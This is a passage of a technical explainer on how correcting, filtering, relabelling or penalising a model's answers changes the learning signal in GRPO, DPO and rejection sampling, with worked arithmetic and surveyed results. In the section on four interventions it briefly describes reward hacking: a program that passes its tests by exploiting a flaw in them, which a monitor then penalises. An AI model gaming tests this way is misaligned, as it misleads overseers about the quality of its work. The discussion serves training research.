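# How correcting a model's mistakes can erase the contrast it learns from

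## How GRPO, DPO and rejection sampling learn from differences

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that ability, such as how it follows instructions, how it works through a maths problem and which requests it refuses. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a short program that runs unit tests or compares a final answer with an answer key.

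In several common training methods, the update depends on some answers to a prompt being rated better than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. Rejection sampling keeps the answers that pass and discards the rest. If a model gives eight equally good or equally bad answers to a question, GRPO learns nothing from their grades.

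An overseer who sees a bad answer will usually want to fix it, remove it or change its grade. Each of these changes what the method compares, and some remove the comparison that would have trained the model not to give that answer. Much of this can be worked out with arithmetic before running any experiment.

### Terms the methods share

For training purposes, a language model is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm, the log-probability, is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, which for a single question is an answer. A rollout is on-policy if the model being trained generated it, rather than a human, a stronger model or an older copy of the model.

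All the methods below move the parameters along gradients of log-probabilities. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the answer y fastest. Statisticians call this gradient the score of y (unrelated to a grade), written s here. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, expresses the updates of supervised learning, rejection sampling, DPO and GRPO as sums of these gradients, each multiplied by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the answers come from and what coefficient each answer gets.

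The score averages to zero over the model's own samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows this by rewriting the sum of π·∇log π over all answers as the sum of ∇π, which is the gradient of the constant 1 because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. So if a method pushed up every sampled answer with equal force, its updates would average to zero.

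A reward is the number a grader gives a rollout, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward, so that a rollout counts as good only if it beats the reward expected on that prompt. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected update unchanged, because the score (the gradient of the rollout's log-probability) averages to zero, and a well-chosen constant makes the updates less noisy.

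The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest of these procedures, trains the model on prompts with good answers, raising the log-probability of every answer with coefficient 1. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT.

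### GRPO

Before GRPO, the standard algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* did away with the second network. For each question the model produces a group of G rollouts (64 in that paper), and the mean reward of the group serves as the baseline. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

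and every token in the rollout receives it. The full objective also contains a KL penalty and a clipping rule, which limits how much credit the optimiser can gain by moving a token's probability away from its value under the model that generated the rollouts.

When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G answers are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G−k))/G. A correct answer then has advantage √((G−k)/k), and an incorrect one −√(k/(G−k)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived these weights and pointed out that each failure weighs more than each success when the model mostly succeeds, and less when it mostly fails. The two sides always balance in total. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains the same result, with the share of correct answers times their advantage and the share of incorrect answers times the size of theirs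 both equal to σ.

From here it is one step to the update itself. Let s̄₊ be the average score of the correct answers and s̄₋ the average score of the incorrect ones. The update is the average of advantage times score over the group. The k correct answers contribute k·√((G−k)/k)·s̄₊, which is √(k(G−k))·s̄₊; the incorrect ones contribute the same factor times −s̄₋. Dividing by G gives

update = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G−k))/G.

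Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The bracket gives the direction of the step, away from what the model wrote when it failed and towards what it wrote when it succeeded. The factor σ sets the size of the step. With eight answers, σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 for six against two, and 0.331 for seven against one. It is zero for a unanimous group, one whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on one large set of maths problems with G = 8.

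The length of the update is σ times the size of the bracket, so their description of σ as the length is a little too strong. The bracket can also be small, for instance when the right and wrong answers are nearly the same text. But σ is the part that depends on the grades alone, so it is the part an overseer changes by altering a grade.

The identity covers binary rewards and the first on-policy step, when the model being updated is still the one that produced the rollouts, and it leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. The original objective also averages over the tokens of each answer, which makes s a per-token average but doesn't change the algebra. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that the clipped objective is still a weighted difference between successes and failures on later steps with the same batch. But the difference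 is now between clipped probability ratios, and a wider gap between those doesn't necessarily mean that the model has come to rank right answers above wrong ones. *MulFeRL* (2026) adds that parameter sharing, finite step sizes and optimisation noise can also distort the actual update.

*DeepSeekMath* gives a GRPO gradient in which the KL penalty is a separate term from the advantage. When every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero but the gradient may not be, because the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

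Correcting every failure in a group removes the learning signal when grading is binary, because all the answers then get the same score. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, which outputs a continuous score and will rarely give eight answers exactly the same number. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, four answers at 0.91 and four at 0.90 receive advantages of +1 and −1, just as four passes and four fails would. With this kind of grader, a model whose failures have all been corrected still learns from whatever trivial differences remain, as strongly as it would from the difference between passing and failing.

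Dr. GRPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, so the multiplier becomes σ² instead of σ. DAPO, another well-known variant, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. A unanimous group provides no learning signal in either variant.

Within a group, all successes share one coefficient and all failures share another, and both depend on k. An overseer who changes the grade of one answer therefore changes the weight of all the others.

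### DPO

Standard training on human preferences used to take two steps: fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, collapsed the two into a single loss. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With π₀ for the reference policy and β for a constant that sets how tightly the model must stay near it, the loss is

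loss = −log sigmoid( β·log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) )

where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward: it is high if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference. The loss falls as the implicit reward of y⁺ pulls ahead of that of y⁻. Differentiating, and stepping downhill, gives

update = β·w·(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻))

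with w = sigmoid(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺). The weight w is large when the model has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks once it has them well apart. Rafailov and colleagues found that without it the model could degenerate.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and w is one half. DPO's first update is then (β/2)(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)). For a GRPO group with one right and one wrong answer, σ is one half and the update is ½(s₊ − s₋), which is the same step up to the constant β.

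If the two answers are identical, their scores are identical and the update is zero, regardless of the label or the value of w. If the answers only begin alike, the terms for their shared opening cancel. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the gradient as a sum over the tokens of y⁺ minus a sum over the tokens of y⁻, where each term is the gradient of one token's log-probability given everything before it. Take the pair "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". For each of the first five words, the token and the text before it are the same in both answers, so the two terms are equal and cancel. This leaves the gradient for "Canberra" minus the gradient for "Sydney", both conditional on the same opening.

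The cancellation stops after the point where the two answers first diverge. If both answers went on with the same sentence about the population, those words would follow different texts, so their gradients would differ and part of the update would go to them. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce structured records in which a preferred and a rejected output may differ by a single label. They found that DPO and related methods put a noticeable share of the update on the format's brackets and field names.

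Correcting only the mistake and leaving the text before it unchanged gives DPO a pair that focuses on the mistake, provided that the overseer keeps the original answer as the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds its training pairs this way. Because DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two answers, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

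DPO also has no counterpart to GRPO's unanimous group, where all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. In every DPO pair, one answer is labelled better, so even if the two are equally good, training moves the model towards the preferred one whenever their texts differ.

### Rejection sampling, and why imitation is different

Rejection sampling fine-tuning has several names, including RAFT. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps: sample several answers to each prompt, keep those with the highest reward (normally the correct ones), and fine-tune on them exactly as in SFT. Accepted answers have coefficient 1 and discarded answers have coefficient 0. Since no coefficient is negative, the method appears to learn only from successes.

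Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what it actually climbs. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, which is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct answers. Then

∇log p = ∇p / p = (sum over correct answers of π·∇log π) / p

and the right-hand side is just the average score of an answer given that it is correct. An accepted on-policy sample is a random draw from precisely that conditional distribution. So the expected update on accepted samples is the gradient of log p. The result is exact if the sampler keeps drawing until it has a set number of correct answers. With a fixed number of draws, and no step when all of them fail, the method climbs a function close to log p that approaches it as the number of draws grows.

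If the filter accepts every answer, p is 1 and log p is 0 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient is zero. This also follows from the property of the score described earlier, that its average over all of the model's own samples is zero. A particular batch will still change the parameters, because the scores of a few samples don't cancel exactly, but these changes average to zero.

Rejection sampling also compares successes with failures, but implicitly, by selecting which samples to train on. Because the average score over all samples is zero, the average over successes determines the average over failures. Let D be the average over successes minus the average over failures, and let p be the success rate. The expected rejection-sampling update is then (1 − p)·D. GRPO with a large group gives √(p(1−p))·D, and REINFORCE, which multiplies each score by the raw 0-or-1 reward, gives p(1−p)·D.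 Davis and Recht express the same relationship through the methods' objectives, which are log p for rejection sampling, the arcsine of √p for GRPO (up to a constant), and p itself for REINFORCE. On a single prompt, the three average updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. All three factors multiplying D reach zero when p reaches 1.

As p approaches zero, however, the factors for GRPO and REINFORCE vanish, while the one for rejection sampling approaches 1. This helps rejection sampling less than it might seem to, because it trains only on correct answers and almost never draws one when p is this low. Davis and Recht say that no refinement of the algorithm will help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

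When a human expert or a stronger model writes the correct answer and the trainer fine-tunes on it, the update uses the same formula as rejection sampling, the gradient of a log-probability with coefficient 1. But the argument that this gradient averages to zero no longer applies, because the answer was not sampled from the model being trained. Even a single correction, with no grade and no other answer to compare it with, moves the model towards the writer, and training on more of the writer's corrections continues to do so until the model writes the same way. This is imitation, and it needs no contrast between answers because it is driven by the difference between the writer and the model.

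A model that imitates a written correction also picks up the writer's phrasing and habits. The update doesn't directly target the model's original mistake, which loses probability only because probabilities must add up to one.

### Four interventions on a group of eight

An overseer who dislikes an answer can treat it in four ways. Repair edits or replaces the answer to make it acceptable. Filtering removes it from training. Relabelling keeps the text but changes the reward, preference or goal attached to it. A penalty is a relabelling that lowers the reward, but it has its own name here because overseers use it against behaviour that a monitor has flagged. A monitor is any classifier, probe or judge model that looks for unwanted behaviour during training.

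The table gives σ and the advantages under each treatment for one GRPO group of eight answers with binary rewards, six of them correct. It also includes a group in which all eight answers failed.

| Group | σ | Advantage of passes | Advantage of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six correct, untouched | 0.433 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| Both failures repaired | 0 | 0 | none left |
| One failure repaired | 0.331 | +0.378, repaired text included | −2.646 |
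| Both failures filtered before the advantages | 0 | 0 | none left |
| Both failures filtered after the advantages | 0.433 | +0.577 | removed |
| One failure relabelled as a pass | 0.331 | +0.378, failed text included | −2.646 |
| Both failures penalised, from 0 to −1 | 0.866 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| One flagged pass penalised, from 1 to 0 | 0.484 | +0.775 | −1.291, flagged text included |
| None correct, untouched | 0 | none | 0 |
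| None correct, one repaired | 0.331 | +2.646 | −0.378 |

In the untouched group of six passes and two failures, each failure carries three times the weight of each success. Repairing both failures turns the group into eight passes, and every advantage becomes zero. The model then learns nothing from the two corrected answers, even if they are excellent, and nothing from its six original successes, because all eight answers now have the same score.

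The contrast is lost because the repaired answers replace the failed ones. If the overseer adds the two repaired answers and keeps the two failures, the group has ten answers, eight of them correct. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +0.5 and each failure gets −2.0, so the contrast remains.

The effect of filtering out failures depends on whether it happens before or after the advantages are computed. If the failures are removed before, the six remaining rewards all equal their mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. If they are removed after, the six successes keep their advantages of +0.577, and the model gets six positive updates and no negative ones, which is in effect rejection sampling. The combined update still points the right way on average, but it is weaker. If the model's true success rate on the prompt is also three in four, the expected update is a quarter of the size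 it would have been with the failures included, or a third if the code divides by six instead of eight. A methods section might describe either pipeline as "we removed the flagged samples", even though the model learns from this prompt only in the second.

Relabelling one failure as a pass is worse than getting no training signal from the group, because training then makes the failed answer more likely. That answer's advantage changes from −1.732 to +0.378. Training discourages the remaining failure more strongly, with an advantage of −2.646, and reinforces the true successes less. Repairing one failure produces the same advantages, but the +0.378 then applies to a corrected answer instead of the mistake. Relabelling both failures leaves the group with no training signal, just as repairing both does.

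Lowering the reward for both failures from 0 to −1 does not change the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform stretching of the reward scale. A penalty has an effect only where it separates answers that previously had the same reward. The important case is an undeserved pass, such as a program that passed its tests by exploiting a flaw in them. If a monitor catches one of the six passes and its reward drops to 0, its advantage falls from +0.577 to −1.291. Filtering out the same answer would have removed the +0.577 without adding a negative advantage.

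The same interventions have different effects in rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, filtering out the two failures changes nothing, because the method already discards them. Repairing them doesn't remove the training signal either, since the model still trains on its own six successes and also imitates two answers written by someone else. Relabelling is harmful, because a failure marked as a pass gets the same coefficient as a true success. In DPO, dropping a pair loses only that comparison, swapping its labels exactly reverses the first update, and repairing the rejected answer until it matches the preferred one reduces the pair's update to zero.

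Repair can destroy contrast in GRPO only if the group had some to begin with. When all eight answers to a prompt fail, repair can create it. Before repair, the rewards and advantages are all 0, so the model gets no signal from a prompt that it badly needs to learn. Repairing one answer raises the group's mean reward to 0.125 and its σ to 0.331, which gives the repaired answer an advantage of +2.646 and each of the seven failures −0.378. The identity still holds, since its algebra does not depend on who wrote the answers. But the large positive term now belongs to a text that the model did not produce, so that part of the update trains the model to imitate whoever wrote it.

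## Corrected answers added to groups in which every attempt failed

If a model solves a prompt with probability p and its attempts are independent, all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G, so a group is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight attempts, that is less than 1% when the model solves the prompt half the time, 43% when it solves it one time in ten, and 92% when it solves it one time in a hundred. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated that most groups of eight are unanimous once the success rate drops below 0.083.

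Bay and Yearick got their figure of 44% by applying this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often the open model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Larger groups are unanimous less often, but the rate falls slowly, from 59% with four attempts to 32% with sixteen and 17% with sixty-four. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either never or always. Bay and Yearick say these problems give no signal at any group size, which is slightly too strong. A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a 53% chance of failing all 64 recorded attempts, but a large enough group would still include a success.

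These figures describe a fixed model. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tracked the same quantity during training. Their advantage collapse rate is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation near zero. They trained six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 maths problems of medium difficulty, using groups of eight attempts. The rate averaged 28% for the largest model and 45% for the smallest. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% all right, so more than a third of the groups with uniform results had no wrong answers to correct. Across 245 runs, a higher rate in the first 100 steps was associated with lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.785). But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can also affect accuracy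 in other ways.

When success is rare, every attempt can fail in nearly all groups. In *ReCast*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to guess which item a user would choose next. After 1,000 steps of GRPO-style training, 88% of groups contained no correct guess, and after 40,000 steps, 85% still contained none.

Fine-tuning on good answers before reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions for 1 to 5.8 passes over the data, then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The longest-trained checkpoint started GRPO with the highest success rate (0.187, against 0.151 for the shortest-trained). But at its best during GRPO, it solved only 48% of test problems at least once in ten tries, against 81% for the shortest-trained. In one run, its success rate fell to 0.02, a rate at which all eight attempts fail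 in 85% of groups. Unanimous groups can explain why the rate didn't recover, but not why it fell, since it started well above 0.083. A second model, which began GRPO with success rates of 0.35 or more, showed no such effect.

### Discarding unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose answers all passed or all failed. Its method, dynamic sampling, draws 16 answers to each prompt and keeps drawing new prompts until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Every update then averages over a full batch of informative prompts, which makes it less noisy. With a 32-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 42 to 50. The DAPO team added it after several other changes, so the eight-point gain is its effect on top of theirs.

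Replacing unanimous groups requires extra generation. He and colleagues found that it took 1.8 times as much generation for rollouts as plain GRPO, and Bay and Yearick's simulation needed 3.5 times as many samples. In He and colleagues' comparison on a standard maths test, GRPO scored 65.0, DAPO's sampling scored 68.3, and dropping the unanimous groups without replacing them scored 67.1. Since those groups had no gradient, the gain from dropping them probably comes from averaging over fewer groups, or from chance.

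The model also learns nothing from the prompts that dynamic sampling drops. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that hard prompts are among the most likely to be dropped, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Its method gives hard prompts more samples. This works as long as the model occasionally succeeds, but at a success rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 attempts at 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%. Beyond some point, it is more efficient to get the correct answer from another source.

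### One inserted answer: ReCast

ReCast repairs a group only if every attempt in it failed. Each item in its recommendation task has a three-part code, and items whose codes start the same way count as similar. For each user, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Sample G guesses and give each a reward, which is normally 1 for the right item and 0 otherwise.
2. Give each guess a closeness score: 1 for the right item, 0.1 if the first two parts of the code match, 0.01 if only the first part matches, and 0 if neither does.
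3. If every reward is zero, replace the guess with the lowest closeness score with a correct answer built from the known right item. If any guess was right, leave the group alone.
4. Pick the guess with the highest reward and the wrong guess with the highest closeness score.
5. Give the first an advantage of +1, the second −1, and everything else 0.

Suppose the right item is 5-2-9, and the eight guesses are 5-2-4, 5-7-1 and six codes that start with the wrong number. ReCast replaces one of the six with 5-2-9, then trains the model towards 5-2-9 and away from 5-2-4. Both codes start with 5-2, so the terms for those numbers cancel, as they do in a DPO pair with a shared beginning. The update therefore falls on the last number. Plain GRPO would train the model away from all seven remaining failures equally, including the five that start with the wrong number.

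With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, ReCast improved first-guess accuracy on five recommendation tasks by 9.1% to 36.6% over the GRPO-style baseline. Absolute accuracy was low, and the 36.6% gain is a rise from 0.41% to 0.56%. The share of groups that needed repair is more informative. It fell from 88% after 1,000 steps to 44% after 20,000, while the baseline's share stayed at about 85%, so the model had learned to find correct items without help.

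Zhang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately. At 1.7 billion parameters, repair alone helped more than the focused update alone. At 8 and 14 billion, the focused update alone helped more, and repair alone sometimes left the model slightly worse than the baseline. They attribute this to larger models already producing their own successes, so that a forced answer pulls them away from what they would naturally generate, but they did not measure this effect directly. None of the four variants simply continued supervised fine-tuning on the correct items, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit comes from contrast and how much from imitation.

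### How foreign the inserted answer is

An inserted answer would do no harm if it looked like something the model might have written on a lucky attempt. Training on the model's own correct answers raises its success rate directly, as in rejection sampling. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, take these answers as the ideal and measure how far other training answers are from them. For a single reference solution r, the distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

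log(p / π(r))

where π(r) is the probability that the model would write exactly that solution. Suppose the solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 0.82. The log-probability of the whole is then about −200, and if p is 1%, the distance is about 195.

Wang and colleagues shorten the distance by showing the model only the beginning of the solution and letting it write the rest. If the continuation is correct, it goes into training, and if not, the full reference does. They prove that after t tokens of the reference the distance becomes

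log(p / π(r)) − d·S + (1−d)·log(1−d)

where d is the probability that the model finds a different correct ending, and S is the negative log-probability of the part of the reference it hasn't seen. The last term is never larger than 1/e in size, so d·S does nearly all the work. In the example, if the model has seen enough that S is down to 100 and half its continuations succeed, the distance drops from 195 to about 145. Showing the model almost everything makes S close to zero, and showing it nothing on a hard problem makes d close to zero. Either way the result is hardly better than copying the reference, so the best place to stop is in between.

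Their method learns during training how much to reveal, and they applied it to GRPO groups in which every attempt failed. Across five maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 67.3% of problems at least once in twelve tries, and an 8-billion-parameter model solved 70.0%. Both results were the best among the methods compared, but both models came slightly behind the strongest alternative on average accuracy per try.

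*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) starts from the model's own text instead of a reference. When an agent fails every attempt at a long task, a second model picks a point in one of the failures and proposes several short continuations. The agent then continues the task from each proposal, and training favours those that led to success.

GRPO's clipping rule also makes it harder for the model to learn from text it didn't write. The usual limit is a 20% increase in a token's probability. *DAPO* points out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 before clipping cuts off further gain from the same batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. An inserted solution is useful because it contains steps the model would rarely have taken, and clipping restricts those steps the most.

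ReCast inserts an answer that is little more than an item code, so there is little risk of the model picking up the phrasing of whoever wrote it. Its results may therefore be weak evidence about inserting a page of mathematics written by someone else.

### Teacher text in the loss or in the prompt

In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared many of these remedies in one set-up. They trained small Qwen3.5 models on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the teacher. They then tested the small models on 16 image, 10 text and 5 video benchmarks. The training data contained no text-only or video questions, so the text and video benchmarks show whether an improvement carries over to other material.

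Several methods use the teacher's text as a training target. Correction-SFT fine-tunes the model on the teacher's corrections of wrong answers, and Error-reflection-SFT fine-tunes it on teacher solutions refined using the model's errors. ReLIFT combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on teacher solutions to questions the model keeps failing. Most of the five "prefix" methods supply the opening of a reference solution, but LUFFY adds complete teacher solutions to the GRPO group.

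Other methods put the help in the prompt, so that the model still writes every token it trains on. Five of them add a hint. Lee and colleagues' method, ZPPO, builds two extra prompts for each question that the model gets wrong more than half the time. One shows a correct answer from a teacher and a wrong answer from the model, unlabeled and in random order. The other lists the model's wrong answers and labels them as wrong. The model samples a new group of answers for each extra prompt, and the original group stays in training unchanged.

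The table gives average scores for models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. Every trained model also used a buffer that brings back hard questions.

| Method | Image, 0.8B | Text, 0.8B | Video, 0.8B | Image, 2B | Text, 2B | Video, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 25.2 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 45.3 | 60.6 |
| Correction-SFT | 41.9 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 57.6 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| Error-reflection-SFT | 42.2 | 24.2 | 47.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 59.6 |
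| GRPO | 45.5 | 28.7 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| ReLIFT | 46.9 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 60.4 | 47.1 | 61.5 |
| Five prefix methods | 44.8–45.4 | 26.5–27.0 | 48.5–49.0 | 59.2–59.5 | 45.8–46.2 | 60.7–60.9 |
| Five hint methods | 45.9–46.8 | 28.3–28.7 | 49.2–49.9 | 59.4–60.2 | 46.9–47.4 | 61.2–61.5 |
| GRPO + wrong answers in prompt | 46.2 | 29.4 | 51.0 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 62.3 |
| GRPO + one right, one wrong | 48.6 | 31.5 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 49.1 | 62.6 |
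| ZPPO (both prompts) | 50.3 | 33.1 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 50.4 | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning on corrections improved scores on images but lowered them on text and video. At 0.8 billion parameters, Correction-SFT gained 0.9 points on images over the untrained model and lost 1.4 on text and 1.6 on video. Compared with GRPO, ReLIFT gained 1.4 points on images and lost 0.6 on text and 0.9 on video. The prefix methods did worse, scoring about two points below GRPO on text and video at the smaller size and gaining almost nothing on images at either size. Most likely, the models absorbed the teacher's way of answering image questions and lost some of the abilities the training data didn't cover.

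These results are somewhat uncertain because many of the gaps are under a point and the team that ran the comparison also developed the winning method. The student models are also very small, and a model closer to its teacher in ability might lose less by imitating it.

Putting hints in the prompt has its own weakness, because users won't supply them. Training on a hinted prompt makes good answers more likely when the hint is present, but the model may not improve without it. Lee and colleagues tested this by showing the 2-billion-parameter model only the correct candidate. It answered 88% of these prompts correctly from the start, and GPT-6 Astra, which they used as a judge, classed 87% of the answers as copied. The model then scored below plain GRPO on the text, image and video benchmarks, and on video it also scored below the untrained model (60.2 against 60.6). The hint helped more when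 the model had to work out which candidate to believe. When it saw one right and one wrong candidate without being told which was which, its accuracy on the hinted prompts started at only 23%, the copying rate was 14%, and its benchmark scores rose.

ZPPO also improved the 2-billion-parameter model's results on the original prompts, without any hint. Of the questions that the model had failed on every attempt, ZPPO brought 28% to a success rate of at least one half, compared with 4% for GRPO with the same buffer. If the teacher can't solve a question either, there is no correct candidate to show, only the list of wrong answers.

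### Signal from failures without a teacher

Some methods create a signal by changing how advantages are calculated. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect score to the calculation, so every answer in an all-wrong group falls below the baseline and gets a negative advantage. He and colleagues add several imaginary rewards, low ones for an all-correct group and slightly positive ones for an all-wrong group. With eight failures and six imaginary rewards, their formula gives each failure an advantage of about −0.73.

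This restores a gradient, but a weak one. Let S₊ be the average score of the model's correct answers and S₋ that of its incorrect ones, where a score is again the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The scores of all the model's answers average to zero, so p·S₊ + (1−p)·S₋ = 0, and therefore

−S₋ = (p / (1−p))·S₊

Pushing all failures down equally moves the model towards correct answers on average, but the push is scaled by p/(1−p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This factor is about a hundredth when p is 1%. When p is zero, the average push is also zero, leaving only noise. The noise may still spread probability onto answers the model hasn't tried, but the grades don't show which of those are correct.

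The ablation in *NGRPO* fits this. On AIME 2025, a summary score over different numbers of tries rose from 28.33 with GRPO to 31.28 with the full method. Most of that rise came from changes to the advantages and the clipping, which brought the score to 30.54 with the all-wrong groups still left out. He and colleagues report larger gains of four to six points over GRPO, but their baseline performed poorly. GRPO cut one 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 86.3 to 65.3, and with their method the score was still only 69.7.

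A better signal has to distinguish one failure from another. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* has a judge model grade the steps of each wrong answer, so an attempt that went wrong late can score higher than one that went wrong at the start. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem, but it must grade the steps correctly. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so even small differences in score can produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

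*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the advantages unchanged and adds a second task. Before an attempt, the model predicts what might go wrong. Afterwards, a copy of the model that can see the attempt and the correct answer judges that prediction token by token, and training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's judgement. The added loss never trains the model's answers directly. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of groups. Reinforcement learning alone ended at 0.0% success, and adding the task raised this to 60.6%. The method needs no stronger teacher, but the copy still needs the correct answer.

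### Groups that already contain a success

No known experiment replaces the failures in a mixed group with corrected answers and measures the effect on training. ReCast does not change mixed groups, and neither do the methods of Wang and colleagues and *When Every Rollout Fails*. Repair slightly harmed ReCast's larger models, but this is not evidence either way, because every attempt in the repaired groups had failed and there was no contrast to erase.

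*Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method. It puts a failed answer in a new prompt with the original question and has the model write eight revised answers. These form a separate group with its own advantages, while the failed answer stays in its original group and keeps its negative advantage. The method also replays some successes and penalises the model for turning a right answer into a wrong one. It gives priority to prompts that the model solves some of the time, so it works mainly on questions whose groups contain both right and wrong answers. On six maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.4%, against 59.8% for GRPO. The revisions double the number of rollouts, and GRPO with twice as many answers per prompt reached 61.1%, so about 3.3 points of the gain remain when both methods generate the same number of rollouts.

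ZPPO also acts on some mixed groups, since it counts any question with a success rate below one half as hard. Like Ren and colleagues' method, it adds new groups and keeps the original failures. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic for a group of six passes and two failures, in which correction does no harm as long as the failures stay in. But neither shows what happens when the failures are removed. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same corrected answers, replacing the failures in one run and keeping them alongside the corrections in the other. With binary rewards and every failure corrected, the copy trained without the failures should learn nothing from those prompts.

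## Mistakes that are fixed before the attempt is scored

An overseer can also step in during an attempt. A safety filter on a robot may replace a dangerous movement with a harmless one, and a language model may revise its first answer before giving a final one. The grader then scores only the corrected attempt, so the reward can be the same as if the mistake had never happened.

Researchers have studied this most in agents that control robots, vehicles and game characters. At each step the agent proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses the term action aliasing for cases where several proposals lead to the same executed action. Those proposals earn the same return (the total reward from that point on), so the return doesn't train the agent to favor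 the safe ones.

### Three ways to credit a corrected action

Suppose a car is at a red light, and the agent proposes driving on with probability 0.5, stopping with probability 0.2 and turning back with probability 0.3. The filter changes driving on to stopping. Stopping earns a reward of 1, and turning back earns 0. The agent computes its probabilities from one number per action, called a logit, and raising an action's logit makes that action more likely. The table shows the average REINFORCE update to each logit, depending on which action gets the credit.

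| Proposal | Credit to the proposal | Credit to the executed action | Proposal, with a penalty of 0.5 | Proposal, with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on (corrected to stop) | +0.15 | −0.35 | +0.025 | −0.10 |
| Stop | +0.06 | +0.56 | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Turn back | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.135 | −0.06 |

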